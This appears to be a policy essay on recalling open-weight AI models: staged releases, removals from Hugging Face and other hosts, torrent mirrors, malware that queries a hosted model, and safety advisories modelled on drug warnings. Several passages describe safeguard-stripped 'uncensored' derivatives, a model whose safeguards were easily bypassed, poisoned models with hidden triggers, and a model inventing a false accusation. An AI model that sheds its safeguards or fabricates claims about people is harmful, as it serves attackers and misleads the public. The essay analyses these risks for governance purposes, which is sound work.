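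When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai then widened access and later released the weights. Until then, Z.ai could have cancelled the release, and nobody outside the company would have had a copy. The previous model, GLM-5.2, had a much shorter trial. Paying subscribers got access on 13 June, and Z.ai released the weights on 16 June.

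The delay gave defenders a head start. Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that included the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Attackers who later get the model can't use flaws fixed during the delay, so this benefit continues after Z.ai loses control of the model.

Two weeks is a short time to find a reason to stop, though. If serious problems come to light at random, on average once every eight weeks, the chance of seeing at least one within two weeks is 1 − e^(−2/8), or about 22%. Vetted security partners are also less likely than the general public to reveal how people will misuse a model. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to get past came out about a month after the weights were released. By then Z.ai couldn't control what people did with the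 weights, as it had acknowledged in August.

A staged release only delays publication unless some finding would stop it. Thinking Machines agrees that the stages shouldn't lead automatically to publication, but it hasn't decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. The Commission could use Article 93 to press the company for an answer. A provider's binding promise to withhold a model's weights until outside evaluators finish their work would be far easier to enforce than a recall.

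Developers might also be able to publish most of a model and withhold part of it. Tse and colleagues mention research that confines selected capabilities to separate modules during training, so that a developer could leave out the module for writing exploits, for example. The developer could offer that module through its own service and withdraw it at any time. So far, researchers have shown this only in small models.

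### How much harm a withdrawal leaves

To estimate what a withdrawal would achieve, one can divide a model's users into groups. Let *s* be the share of the total harm that a group causes, *r* the fraction of that harm that comes from people whom the withdrawal reaches, and *c* the fraction of harm among them that stops because they comply. For users of an inference provider, it is enough for the provider to get the message and switch the model off. The fraction of the original harm that remains is

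*R* = Σ *s* × (1 − *r* × *c*).

The table applies this formula to two models, using invented figures. Most harm from Model A is accidental, as with bad medical advice, while most harm from Model B is deliberate, as with malware.

| Group | Reach | Compliance | Share of A's harm | Left after withdrawal | Share of B's harm | Left after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted users | 0.9 | 0.95 | 70% | 10.2% | 20% | 2.9% |
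| Cooperative self-hosters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 15.0% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Deliberate misusers | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Total | | | 100% | about 35% | 100% | about 80% |

The same withdrawal therefore removes nearly two thirds of the harm from Model A but only a fifth of the harm from Model B. Running the withdrawal better would make little difference. If every inference provider switched the model off, the remaining harm would fall to 25% for Model A and 77.5% for Model B. Notifying 90% of the cooperative self-hosters instead of half would cut another four percentage points for A and two for B. The remaining harm can't fall below the misusers' share, even if the developer and the platforms get everyone else to stop using the model.

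These are shares of harm, which can differ greatly from shares of users. If one user in 100 misuses a model and causes 200 times as much harm as each of the others, misusers account for about two thirds of the total. A regulator couldn't work out the shares from download counts or traffic figures and would have to estimate them from reports of harm, which are incomplete. Since misuse is probably harder to detect than other harm, the reports are likely to make a withdrawal look more effective than it would be.

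Setting reach and compliance to zero for all misusers is too pessimistic about casual ones, who will give up if the model is no longer on a well-known site. If a withdrawal stopped a fifth of the misuse, the harm left from Model B would fall from about 80% to 66%. Other people may get round the withdrawal. If an inference provider drops the model, its customers can download a copy from elsewhere, and those who do haven't complied, even though the provider has.

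The formula also omits the harm people do with other models after a withdrawal. If half of the harm that a withdrawal prevents comes back this way, the remaining harm for Model A rises from 35% to about 68%. Thinking Machines judged it reasonably safe to release its Inkling models partly because people could already download others that were at least as capable in dangerous fields. For the same reason, withdrawing Inkling would do little to prevent misuse. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases even when each one looks acceptable, and a regulator that withdrew models one at a time would have trouble reversing the total increase. Withdrawal works better against a fault peculiar to one model, because most people who switch to another model will no longer be exposed to it.

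## Removing models from hosting services

Most people get open models from a handful of companies, so a developer or regulator that wants to withdraw one will go to those companies first. A hosting platform can stop offering the weights for download, and an inference provider can stop running the model for its customers. Hugging Face can do both, because it stores models and also passes customers' requests on to inference providers. The two measures reach different people:

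| User | If downloads end | If hosted inference ends |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants the model for the first time | Must find another copy | Must find another provider or download it |
| Someone who already runs a copy | No effect | No effect |
| A provider's customer | No effect, since the provider has its own copy | Loses the model at once |
| Software that downloads the weights to each new server | Fails on the next new server | No effect |

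The case in the last row is the closest that ending downloads comes to a recall, and it mostly affects honest users. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that Hugging Face's address is the default in the software library that fetches models from it. If a model disappears from that address, programs can stop working at companies that never heard about the removal.

Ending inference is quicker and more complete, but each provider can cut off only its own customers. One reseller offers versions of GLM-5.3 without safeguards from several providers under a single name and switches providers if the first is unavailable, so its customers might not notice if one provider dropped the model.

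### How a removal happens

A removal usually starts with a complaint from a developer, a victim, a researcher or a journalist. If the complaint is about copyright, American law gives the host a strong reason to act, because a host that promptly removes material after a valid complaint is not liable for what its users uploaded. If the uploader objects, the host can restore the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court.

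Copyright complaints work better against copies of leaked models than against copies of openly released ones. A developer whose licence forbids redistribution can ask a platform to remove a copy, although it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program rather than a person produced them. A developer that chose Apache 2.0 has no copyright complaint against mirrors, even if it later discovers a dangerous fault and deletes its own repository.

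Other laws cover a model's output but not the model itself. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, real or fabricated, that were published without the consent of the person shown, within 48 hours of a valid request from that person. The student whose classmate made sexual images of her could use the Act to have a site remove the images, but not to have a hosting service remove the model.

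Most other complaints depend on the platform's own rules. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A platform that finds a breach can ask the uploader to change the page. It can also hide the model from searches, require users to request access, disable the files or delete the whole repository.

A gate requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions before they download a model. It barely slows anyone down if approval is automatic, but it creates a list of the accounts that downloaded the model, which would help with a recall.

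Deleting a model's repository does not delete the models derived from it. A merged or compressed version contains a complete set of weights and works as before. Some fine-tuned versions are small add-on files that record only the changes, and these do not work without the parent model. Removing a popular parent therefore prevents new users from running many add-ons until they find a mirror of the parent.

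### Six removals compared

| Model | Who acted | Stated reason | Time available | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | Risk of harm from hateful output | Days | A copy on the Internet Archive |
| LLaMA, 2023 | GitHub, at Meta's request | Breach of copyright after a leak | Weeks | Torrents |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft | Missing safety test | About a day | Re-uploads and hosted versions |
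| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway | None | Nearly two years | Mirrors and derivatives |
| Models of real people, 2025 | Civitai | New laws and payment problems | Over two years for the oldest | Thousands of re-uploads |
| Gemma, 2025 | Google, on one website | False statements to the public | Months | API access and the weights |

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an open model on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He then let the model post there without disclosing that it was a bot. Hugging Face first restricted access to the weights and then disabled downloads, but left up a page explaining why. Few people had a legitimate use for the model, so removing it did little harm, and anyone who still wants it has to search for it under a name with a bad reputation.

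Meta intended LLaMA only for approved researchers. In March 2023, about a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other. No company stores a torrent's contents, so Meta had no host to complain to. It instead filed copyright complaints against targets it could reach, such as a script on GitHub that downloaded the weights. Four months later, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for open download, which made the leaked copies much less important.

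Microsoft's researchers deleted WizardLM-2 from Hugging Face because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, a test that the company's release process required. Nobody had reported a fault. Other people had already copied the weights, and the licence let them upload the copies to Hugging Face again. Inference providers also kept selling access to the largest version, so customers could still use the withdrawn model without downloading it.

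A simple calculation shows how little time a developer has. Suppose that people download a new model 200 times an hour, and that one downloader in 1,000 will re-upload it. The expected number of re-uploaders after *t* hours is 0.2*t*, and the chance that there are none is

e^(−0.2*t*).

The chance of a clean withdrawal is 82% after one hour, 37% after five and less than 1% after a day. These figures are invented, but the chance falls quickly for any popular model, and a safety problem that takes weeks to discover will be found far too late for a clean withdrawal.

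Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 without explanation. Eight months earlier, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links from which the model's training data was drawn, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway may have removed the model because of these findings or for commercial reasons. The removal broke tutorials and programs that fetched the model under Runway's name. Users soon put a mirror on Hugging Face under a new account, which restored access for both researchers and people who make abuse images.

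Civitai, a site for sharing image models, is the largest of these cases. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly available models for making images of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws. It was also losing its card-payment processor over explicit content.

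Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that Civitai users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The uploads had uninformative names, but a separate website helped people find the models they wanted. If both counts cover roughly the same kind of model, about one in seven reappeared in this archive. That is a better result than "whack-a-mole" suggests, though the archive may have contained the most popular models, and other archives may exist. The problem persisted a year later, when *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) covered a new investigation of the platform.

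Google's removal of Gemma affected only hosted use. In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had generated a false sexual assault allegation against her, with links to non-existent news reports. Within days, Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, a website where anyone could type questions to it. Google said it had built the model for developers and never meant it as a source of facts for the public. Developers kept their access through the API, and anyone could still download the weights.

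Removing the model from the website did not correct the fault, but it was a reasonable response to the harm. The people most likely to believe an accusation the model had invented were those who typed a question into the site and took the answer at face value. A drug regulator does something similar when it restricts a medicine to patients whose doctors can watch for side effects. Removal would have made less sense as a response to malware or abuse images, since people who make those are generally willing to download the weights.

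### Datasets that stayed in use

There is better evidence on withdrawn datasets than on withdrawn models, because research papers usually name their datasets. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The creators had withdrawn two of them in 2019 after criticism over privacy. One was Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, many of whom didn't know they were in it. The other was DukeMTMC, surveillance video of students on an American campus.

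Both datasets stayed available through copies and derived datasets, and they appeared in hundreds of papers published after the withdrawals. Some of the researchers behind these papers had probably finished their experiments before 2019, since papers take months to appear. Others had found a copy, and the original creators hadn't clearly told people to stop using the data or explained what was wrong with it. Models that other researchers had already trained on the images also stayed online.

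These users should have been among the easiest to reach, because they worked under their own names, had ethics committees and gained nothing by hiding what they used. So many of them kept using the datasets after they were removed that it suggests removing a model without comment, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, would also work poorly. This is weaker evidence about removals that come with a clear reason, because the dataset creators never really gave one.

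### Deleted names

Removal can also create a danger, because Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name followed by its model name. If a developer deletes its account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and put a different file at the same address. Software that still requests the original will then download the replacement.

In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still listed some models whose original accounts no longer existed. The team registered the abandoned account names and uploaded files containing its own code, which gave it access to the cloud machines that ran the models. After the team reported the problem, Google began checking its catalogue daily for abandoned models.

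If a developer deletes its account, a stranger may be able to register the same name and publish a different model at the old address. Users can guard against this by requesting an exact version of a model or checking the file's hash. It would be safer still for platforms never to reissue the name of an account that had published models. A developer that withdraws a model should also keep its account, so that nobody else can take the name, and leave an explanation at the old address for existing users.

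### Hugging Face's position in 2026

The main argument about removals in 2026 concerns derivatives without safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 such derivatives on Hugging Face in July, counted by labels such as "uncensored". They made up about 0.2% of the platform's 3 million models. The figure is as rough as other counts of derivatives, and it misses unlabelled models.

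In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found the same uploader still offering another GLM-5.3 derivative, with its safeguards stripped out, to anyone who accepted some conditions. In the uploader's own tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A second uploader described a GLM-5.3 version as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

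Hugging Face's policy makes removal decisions difficult because it depends on what somebody designed a model to do. Two derivatives of GLM-5.3 may behave almost identically even though one uploader mentions hacking and the other mentions freedom from censorship. If the platform removes only the models that advertise a criminal use, uploaders will learn to write blander descriptions. That would make harmful derivatives harder for researchers to find and count, without making them any less capable.

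Hugging Face could instead decide by what a model can do. For example, it might accept uncensored versions of small models but gate or refuse any version of a model that can build working exploits in tests, as Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3 could. Such a rule would be easier to apply consistently, because a derivative's parent and size are easier to establish than its maker's intentions. But it would also restrict models made by honest researchers, who would need a way to apply for access. Tse and colleagues consider platforms one of the main places left to check users' identities once a developer has given up control, though they don't say who should pay for the checks.

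A rule against malware hidden in the model file is much easier to enforce. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that carried a Windows trojan or tampered instructions. One account had uploaded two of them within the previous week, advertising both as "uncensored". Nobody defended these files, and Hugging Face disabled them. But users had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and a copy of one was still available through Ollama.

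### The defence of models without safeguards

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, a stripped model is no more a weapon than a search engine is, and the refusals he removes are a form of censorship. Weidmann also says that most demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). He is in a position to hear from many users, but he has a stake in saying so, and people planning crimes are unlikely to tell him.

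Security work provides the best examples of legitimate demand. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks that freely distributed models without safeguards attract criminals, but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Hugging Face found after the July break-in that a model that refuses to discuss attack code is of little use to somebody who has just been attacked. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) advises other companies to set up an open model of their own before they need one.

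That experience supports releasing open weights more than it supports releasing models with their safeguards removed. Hugging Face did its analysis with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released with safeguards, however weak. Defenders may sometimes need a model without safeguards, but the July case doesn't show how often.

A skilled criminal can remove a model's safeguards without help. Woodward replies that a few people doing this privately differs from a popular website offering the result to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, particularly as nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research explained how refusal works inside language models, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to find ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

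### Nvidia's purchase and the mirror sites

A hosting company's rules matter more when most models pass through its site. On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), but neither promise settles which models the platform will refuse to host.

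Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face hasn't closed, so Hugging Face's current management still decides which models to remove. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree.

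Several sites now offer copies of open models meant to stay available if the originals are removed. Pirate Face turns Hugging Face models into torrents and describes more than 669,000 as eligible. Hugging Bay publishes files with their hashes, and llama.garden lists torrents that users submit. The anonymous 0dev post *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives* connects interest in such sites with worries about Nvidia's purchase offer, but it isn't clear that the offer prompted the creation of any of them.

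The torrent network is so far not strong enough to guarantee the permanence it promises. A torrent works only while somebody with a complete copy, called a seeder, is online. Pirate Face's front page showed seven seeders for Qwen3.8-27B but only one for the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (765 GB). If each seeder is online half the time, independently of the others, a model with seven seeders is available more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.5⁷), and a model with one is available half the time. llama.garden has a button for reporting torrents that have no seeders. For now, Pirate Face can also fetch the files from Hugging Face, so nobody will know how well the torrents work alone until Hugging Face removes a model that many people want.

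A smaller archive concentrates on models that its members think are most likely to disappear. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only torrent site that admits people by application or invitation. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy. At the end of November, the site's public catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 GB, and 23 of them were models with their refusals removed. Every original was still available ungated on Hugging Face on 1 December.

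This makes a late removal less useful than one a year earlier. If Hugging Face deleted all 23 tomorrow, casual users would no longer see them, but people who had joined a group to preserve them would already have verified copies.

### Cutting off malware that calls a hosted model

Ending hosted inference can sometimes stop harm that is already under way, which ending downloads can't do. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to government officials from a hijacked account. On an infected computer, LameHug sent a written request through Hugging Face's service to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents, which the malware then ran. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence,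 to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

Removing the model's weights from Hugging Face's download pages would not have stopped the malware LameHug, which never downloaded them. Revoking the attackers' access to the hosted model would have stopped every infected computer from getting new commands, but the attackers had prepared for this. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found 284 access tokens in the malware, which needed only one working token to get commands. If a provider cancelled 95% of them, about 14 would be left. The provider would do better to extract the whole list from a captured copy of the malware and cancel all the tokens together.

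The provider, unlike the developer of the weights, could also help the victims. The requests came from the infected computers, so the provider's logs might contain their network addresses as well as the malware's standard wording. If the provider searched for that wording before cancelling the tokens, it could tell CERT-UA which organisations to warn. Simply removing the model would lose this chance and cut off many programmers who used it for ordinary work.

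None of this would have stopped the attackers for long. They could have switched the next version of the malware to another provider or run the model on a rented machine, since a model with 32 billion weights fits on a single data-centre processor. They may not have needed a model at all, because the commands were routine enough to write into the malware in advance. Cutting access was worthwhile against the copies already in circulation, but each new version would have needed the same response.

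### Who gives up and who moves

The more hopeful estimate of the harm left after a withdrawal was based on the assumption that removal deters casual users. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tracked the users of a removed model to find out how many stopped, how many found the same model elsewhere and how many switched to another.

Film piracy offers some evidence on whether removing a model from hosting services would reduce its use. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examined court orders that made British internet companies block piracy sites. When the companies blocked only The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users mostly went to other piracy sites or got round the block, and paid services gained nothing measurable. When the companies blocked 19 large sites in 2013, affected users increased their visits to paid streaming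 services by 12%.

The October removal from Hugging Face resembles the Pirate Bay block, because a user who wanted that version of GLM-5.3 could find a near-equivalent on the same site, by the same uploader. Civitai's ban was closer to the later block, because it removed a whole category from the site that hosted most of it. The comparison is limited because people who gave up pirated films could pay for legal ones, but there is no lawful substitute for a model that makes sexual images of a classmate. Some users of those models may have given up, and others may have searched harder.

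People who do move may go somewhere with less oversight. Hugging Face shows how often users download a model and usually which parent model it came from, and it has staff who can respond to a victim. Outsiders can see much less of what happens on a members-only torrent site, and no operator can delete every copy of a model shared by torrent. A regulator that drives dangerous derivatives off the main platforms could therefore lose track of their spread. This risk is a reason to be selective about removals, but it hardly justifies leaving up a model whose only purpose is to generate nude images of real people.

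Removal also makes some research harder. Scientists who used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a baseline needed the same weights to repeat one another's experiments. Investigators may also need a removed model, for instance to test whether its file matches one on a seized computer or whether it could have produced a particular output. A platform could meet both needs by disabling public downloads, keeping the files, download history and page, and giving vetted researchers access.

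The platform should also send the removed file's hash to other hosts so that they can block exact copies. It should probably do this privately, because a public hash also lets downloaders confirm that a copy from another source is genuine. Pirate Face, for example, advertises that it checks its torrents against the hashes on Hugging Face.

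## Advisories to people who keep using the model

Removing a model from hosting services does not protect a hospital that already runs its own copy, or the patients who depend on it. The developer can still publish an advisory, which is a warning that tells users about a defect and what to do about it. An advisory may be the only part of a withdrawal that reaches people who keep using the model.

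### What an advisory has to say

An advisory should identify the affected files by hash as well as name, because derivatives often have new names. It should describe what the model does wrong and under what conditions, so readers can quickly tell whether the defect affects them. Severity depends on use, since a fault that could kill a patient may not matter to a novelist. The advisory should also give an action readers can take themselves and the date of the latest revision, because developers rarely know the full extent of a fault when they first announce it.

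Here is a short example for Larkfield-9B, an invented open model, and its equally invented derivatives:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Affected files | Larkfield-9B, versions 1.0 and 1.1 (hashes attached). Also affected: Larkfield-9B-4bit and WardNotes-9B. Tested without finding the fault: LarkCode-9B (2,000 prompts). Treat other derivatives as affected until someone tests them. |
| Defect | The model sometimes ignores the decimal comma in a dose, so that "0,5 mg" becomes "5 mg". |
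| Conditions | Text that uses decimal commas, as in German or French. The error occurred in 1.2% of test prompts with the original model and 4% with the 4-bit copy. It did not occur with decimal points. |
| Severity | High if anyone may act on a dose without checking it. Low for other uses. |
| Action | Stop using the model to read or write doses. If you can't stop at once, convert decimal commas to points before the text reaches the model. Forward this notice to anyone you supply. |
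| Revision | Second version, 4 December 2026. Adds WardNotes-9B. First published on 20 November 2026. |

The list of affected files takes the most work to compile. Larkfield's developer can test only the derivatives it knows about, so it asks users of any others to assume that theirs have the fault. It also helps to list the derivatives that seem to be safe, because their users might otherwise abandon a sound model. LarkCode-9B, for example, made fewer errors in 2,000 prompts than the roughly 24 expected if it had the fault at the original's rate.

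### What drug warnings achieved

In June 1998, the FDA decided that the heartburn drug cisapride was too dangerous for people with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines, because it could fatally disturb their heart rhythm. The agency strengthened the drug's boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before the warning with the year after, using the records of two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme. These included 24,840 cisapride users in the first year and 22,459 in the second.

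After the warning, the share of users who should not have been taking cisapride fell from 26% to 24% in one organisation, from 30% to 28% in the other, and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid. The improvement was minor even among people who started the drug after the warning. By early 2000, the FDA was telling doctors to prescribe cisapride only as a last resort and only after an electrocardiogram (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). The drug left general sale later that year.

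The FDA asked doctors to regularly test the livers of patients taking the diabetes drug troglitazone. It tightened this advice in stages, from no required tests to six in the first year of treatment, then eight, then twelve, and doctors received a letter each time. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied the results in 2001, and Worst Pills, Best Pills' *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001) summarises their figures. The share of patients tested before starting the drug rose from 15% to 45%. But in the last period studied, only 33% had a test after one month of treatment, 13% had one after five months, and fewer than 5% had every recommended test.

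*A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol* (Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy, 2003) found a similar problem at a hospital for American veterans. Full liver monitoring was done for 6% of its patients on troglitazone, compared with 54% of those on rosiglitazone, a related drug. Rosiglitazone may have had an easier testing schedule, or the staff may have learned from their experience with troglitazone.

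These two drugs were not unusual. Dusetzina (2011), in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, presented a review of 49 studies covering 16 drugs or classes of drug, which she and her colleagues published in full the following year. The effect depended heavily on what the FDA had asked for:

| What the warning asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| More tests or check-ups | No large or lasting change |
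| Not prescribing two drugs together | Gradual decline, mostly after more than a year or repeated warnings |
| Not using the drug in one group of patients | Decline in that group, and in other patients too |
| General caution | Responses varied widely |

*Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US government summary of the review, adds that the declines were often large in targeted groups but modest in other patients. Doctors responded more when a warning was specific, when the FDA repeated it, and when patients had another drug to switch to. New prescriptions changed more readily than existing ones. Many doctors and patients didn't know what the FDA had recommended.

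Some of the successes reported in this literature may be exaggerated. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that many studies only compare use before and after a warning, so they may credit the warning with a decline that had already begun. Studies that allow for existing trends tend to find smaller or mixed effects. This problem doesn't make the cisapride warning look any more effective, since use hardly declined after it.

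Telling patients directly may help. In May 2007, the FDA and the press publicised a possible link between rosiglitazone and heart attacks. *Clinical Consequences of Disseminating the Rosiglitazone FDA Safety Warning* (2010) describes sweeping changes in treatment, initiated by both patients and doctors, after both were notified of the alert. Patients had an obvious reason to ask for a different treatment, and changing a prescription takes one appointment, whereas troglitazone's liver tests had to continue for months.

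Putting the warning where someone is about to make the mistake also helps. Worst Pills, Best Pills reports a study of 131,485 cisapride prescriptions from when the label already carried warnings. In 3.4% of cases, the patient was also receiving a drug that should not be combined with cisapride. The same doctor had prescribed both drugs in half of those cases, and the same pharmacy had supplied both in 89%, so the pharmacy's computer usually had the information needed to flag the combination.

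Warnings can also do harm by putting people off a useful product. After FDA warnings about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, its use in Medicaid fell by 38%. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* also found a decrease in the veterans' health system and suggests that this decrease may have damaged public health, though the study couldn't separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of the health system's own guidance. Similarly, a vague advisory about Larkfield-9B could lead a clinic to switch to a model with worse faults that nobody has reported.

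An advisory for a model should therefore specify one definite change, offer an alternative and go out more than once. If it recommended that a nurse check every dose, the checks would probably lapse, as troglitazone's liver tests did. A programmer, however, can take a few minutes to make the software convert decimal commas to points every time. This is a reason to expect advisories about models to work somewhat better than advisories about drugs, provided that they reach the programmer.

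### Model cards and the pages of derivatives

The obvious place for an advisory is the model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model on a hosting platform. The developer can edit it within minutes. New users may see the advisory, but someone who downloaded the model last year has little reason to return to the page.

Existing model cards are a weak starting point for advisories. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had some safety information, but this was often a general disclaimer, such as that the model may generate harmful content. A hospital can't learn from such a disclaimer which outputs to distrust or when. Popular models were no better documented than the others, so developers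 evidently don't improve their cards when more people depend on them.

A bigger problem is that every derivative has its own card, which the original developer can't edit. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how well one kind of text, restrictions on harmful uses, carries over from parent to derivative. They collected 2,142,823 model repositories from Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between models and their parents. They selected 1,916 models that had no parent and whose licences restricted harmful uses, and looked for similar restrictions in 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A program classified the licences and was right on about 95% of a checked sample of 200.

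The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. On Xu and colleagues' fitted curve, that share is about 20% after three steps and 7% after five. They also checked whether the public records of a model and its ancestors were complete enough to work out what terms applied. They were for only 38% of models one step from the source. The figure rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

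For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Starting from packages with a strict licence, they found that average licence strictness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 1 to 0.42 over two steps and then levelled off. They attribute the difference between software and models to the fact that software packages list the other packages they need in a machine-readable form, whereas someone who makes a derivative of a model has to restate its terms by hand. The explanation is plausible, though the two measures differ and strict software licences also impose legal duties on people who reuse the code.

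Restrictions have a large advantage over advisories in reaching a derivative's model card, because they are already on the parent's card when someone makes the derivative, so that person can copy them. An advisory usually comes months later, and it reaches the derivative's card only if the maker hears about it and edits the page. The makers of abandoned derivatives may never return to do this. Makers who do hear about a warning might be more likely to copy it than a restriction, because they gain nothing by hiding a fault that could embarrass them.

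A platform could avoid this problem by displaying the parent's advisory on every derivative's page. Hugging Face already links to a newer version of a model if the developer names one, and it labels files in which its scanners find malicious code. It also records the parents that uploaders declare, but it doesn't appear to have a standard banner for defects that derivatives inherit from them.

Such a banner would miss derivatives with no declared parent unless the platform tested their weights for lineage. Xu and colleagues simulated rules for models with no usable licence information, and their results suggest how much this gap could matter. Letting these models inherit their ancestors' terms did not extend the seven-step limit while the platform applied the rule to fewer than half of them, partly because many had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring uploaders to declare terms, with a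 restrictive licence as the default, extended the limit to an average of about 20 steps when the platform applied the requirement to 75% of these models. The equivalent for advisories would be to require every uploader to name a parent or state that there isn't one.

### Identifiers and inventories

Security teams usually learn about faults in ordinary software through the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly disclosed security flaw a number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) explain that the number lets parties be confident they are discussing the same flaw. Several hundred organisations, many of them software companies, can assign numbers. A company can then search for a CVE number in its scanning tools instead of reading every supplier's announcements.

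The CVE Program has found it hard to decide how to handle models. When its AI working group asked which AI problems deserved a CVE number, the answers were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems lie in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. For example, if malicious code runs when a program opens a model file, the flaw is normally in the program or the file format.

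A CVE number is for a weakness that breaks a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that when a carefully worded prompt gets past a model's safeguards, the model is working as trained, and the application should have blocked the prompt. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query because a badly written website passed the query on. It also objects that nearly all models are open to such attacks, so users would learn nothing useful from a number for one model. It makes one exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour.

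NVIDIA publishes open models and would rather not have CVE numbers assigned to them, but its argument against doing so is reasonable for weaknesses that all models share. It is less convincing for a fault found in only one model family. A CVE number for the Larkfield defect would help users find it, and the defect has a specific fix. It would probably still not qualify, because misreading a dose is an error that involves no security breach. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about attacks on AI. A model that is merely wrong about medicine fits neither of the AI categories.

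Another body could number such faults, and the AI Vulnerability Database would be a natural candidate because it already accepts reports of hazards. Who issues the number matters less than whether model cards, hosting platforms and inference providers all use the same one.

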